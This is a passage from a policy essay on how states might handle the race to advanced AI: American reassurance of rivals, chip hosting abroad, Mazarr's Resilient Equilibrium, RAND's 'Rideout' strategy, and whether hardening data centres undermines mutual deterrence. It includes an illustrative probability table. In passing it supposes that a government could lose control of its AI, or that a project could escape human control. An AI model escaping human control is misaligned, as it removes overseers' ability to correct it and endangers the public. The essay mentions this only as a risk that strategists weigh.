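### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid of it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. Such reassurance is meant to protect the United States from a preventive attack, and does not require Americans to slow down.

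Delaney's doubt that any promise could bind a dominant state applies here too. The state's leaders might change, or might want more once they could get it. Even a large sacrifice now would do little to prove that the state's intentions were peaceful. An aggressive government would willingly make the same sacrifice, because it gains even more than a peaceful one from preventing an attack while its AI is unfinished.

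A penalty that the United States would suffer only if it broke its promise is more convincing. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But a dominant United States might take the chips back by force, or decide that they were worth little compared with what it stood to gain.

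Their milder, more practical suggestions are that developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and that Congress require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter, because an attack with AI-designed weapons might last less than a week and involve no troops. A 2014 bill would not have covered such an attack, since it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

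Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would probably fail against a rival that was certain the United States would be dominant and hostile, but that a real rival would be unsure of both. To see how much reassurance could then matter under the earlier rule for when an attack is worthwhile, suppose Beijing sees a 60% chance that a dominant United States would use its power against China, and reassurance cuts that to 30%. The table keeps the other values from the original example.

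| Chance of American dominance, in Beijing's view | Highest acceptable chance of general war, without reassurance | With reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 4% | 1% |

If Beijing thinks an attack carries a 5% chance of general war, reassurance prevents the attack only in the middle row. In the top row Beijing attacks anyway, and in the bottom row it would not have attacked even without reassurance.

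Reassurance can ease only the fear of being dominated. An American promise not to attack China would not comfort a Chinese government that expected the Americans to lose control of their AI.

### Resilience in place of sabotage

Mazarr, who thinks threats of sabotage would make war more likely, proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also watch foreign AI closely, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and prepare American society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. He accepts that neither government would trust the promises alone, so he also wants the United States to protect its AI sites and to preserve its ability to retaliate in many ways.

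Two other RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

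Both strategies have much narrower goals than victory, but they also give up on denial, because neither would keep a rival's AI below a dangerous level. Giving up on denial is reasonable if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, leaving time to answer each new threat. But if one project could produce a decisive advantage within months, a resilient country might survive an attack on its data centres and still lose the contest.

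### Hardening and mutual vulnerability

Mazarr's advice to protect AI sites conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side being able to wreck the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and they expect a secretive, heavily protected race to cause panic.

Once hardening is complete, it does make an attack less attractive. In the original example, if an attack would remove only 10% of the danger after hardening, instead of 40%, the highest acceptable chance of general war would fall from 10% to 1%. But the work could take years, and a rival watching it would know that its best opportunity to attack was passing. A state that hardens its sites may therefore be in the greatest danger during construction.

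After both sides had finished, neither could easily stop the other. If AI advanced as gradually as Mazarr expects, each government could worry less about sudden attacks. But if a single project could bring dominance or escape human control, other states would have lost their means of stopping it. Governments have to choose how to build their data centres before they know which forecast is right.

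How a government protects its data centres also affects whether an agreement is possible later. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips in fewer places, partly because other states could then disable them more easily, and they advise governments not to build secret data centres in the meantime. Hiding chips damages a future treaty more than defending them does. Inspectors can count chips inside a mountain or behind anti-aircraft missiles, provided the government admits that the site exists and lets them in. A government that wanted protection now and a treaty later could defend its data centres without hiding them, so that rivals would find them harder to destroy but would still know how many chips it had.
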